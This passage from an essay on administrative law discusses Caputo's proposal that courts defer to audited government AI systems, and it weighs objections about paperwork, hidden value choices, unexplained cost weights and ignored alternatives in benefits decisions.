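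Courts would then practice what Caputo calls deference to audit. If an agency had tested and monitored its system as the law required, and independent auditors had confirmed this, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed. Judges are better at checking whether an agency followed a testing procedure than at evaluating a model, and correcting one central system helps everyone whose case it handles. The auditors would need skills that Caputo admits many public bodies still lack.

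One objection is that these requirements add paperwork to a government that already has too much. Caputo describes how the United States took three years to change one number in its air quality rules, with 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction. He replies that agencies can reuse audits across many decisions and automate much of the work, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the complexity of what agencies do. He accepts that his proposal fails if it doesn't.

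A more serious objection to the division of labor is that a complete dossier may not reveal a value choice. Auditors could confirm that a benefits system's scores are calibrated, that it performs equally well for every group and that staff monitor it daily, without learning why the agency sets the cost of a needless check at $100. If the auditors measured the system's success with a formula that includes the $100, a high mark would only confirm that the system does what the formula rewards.

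Caputo anticipates part of this objection. He warns of "value laundering", in which officials pass off a political choice as a technical result, and wants agencies to explain in the record how they set weights and acceptable error rates. He also suggests that AI could show legislators how an agency's conclusion would change under other assumptions. These requirements do more to expose value choices than the audits. But an agency can disclose only the value choices it recognizes, and the designers who labeled Amsterdam's training cases might have described their work as data preparation. Deference could make this worse if judges presumed everything in the technical part of the record was reasonable.

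### Hidden aims, ignored alternatives and unexplained weights

A duty to give reasons best exposes a hidden aim when the record contains both the stated aim and what the system actually follows. If a benefits agency claims to want accurate payments but its formula counts only overpayments, anyone who reads both can see the difference. For a language-model agent, the record would need its full instructions and its results on a varied set of test cases. An agency can still avoid exposure by stating an aim so vague that any formula would fit it. For example, "protecting the integrity of the program" fits both paying everyone the right amount and frightening people out of claiming.

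Outsiders can raise alternatives more easily, because doing so doesn't require access to the system. When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually has to invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A claimants' group could ask why the agency doesn't phone people before stopping their payments, and the agency would have to answer even if its optimizer had never evaluated that option. But the agency only has to address alternatives that are reasonably obvious or that somebody proposes. And if it treats the system's settings as internal technical matters and never proposes a rule, outsiders may not get the chance to comment.

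Weights are the hardest to justify, since no evidence can prove that avoiding a needless check is worth exactly $100. But an agency doesn't have to defend the figure to the dollar. In the example with a permitted range of $100 to $200, the agency would check everyone only if the figure were below about $111. An agency that chose $100 would therefore only have to explain why sparing an honest claimant a check is worth less than that. It could describe what a check involves and report what claimants thought of being checked. A court would probably accept any sensible answer, and might accept an equally sensible argument for $200. Claimants and legislators would at least know which judgment had led the agency to check 8,000 more people, and could try to change it.
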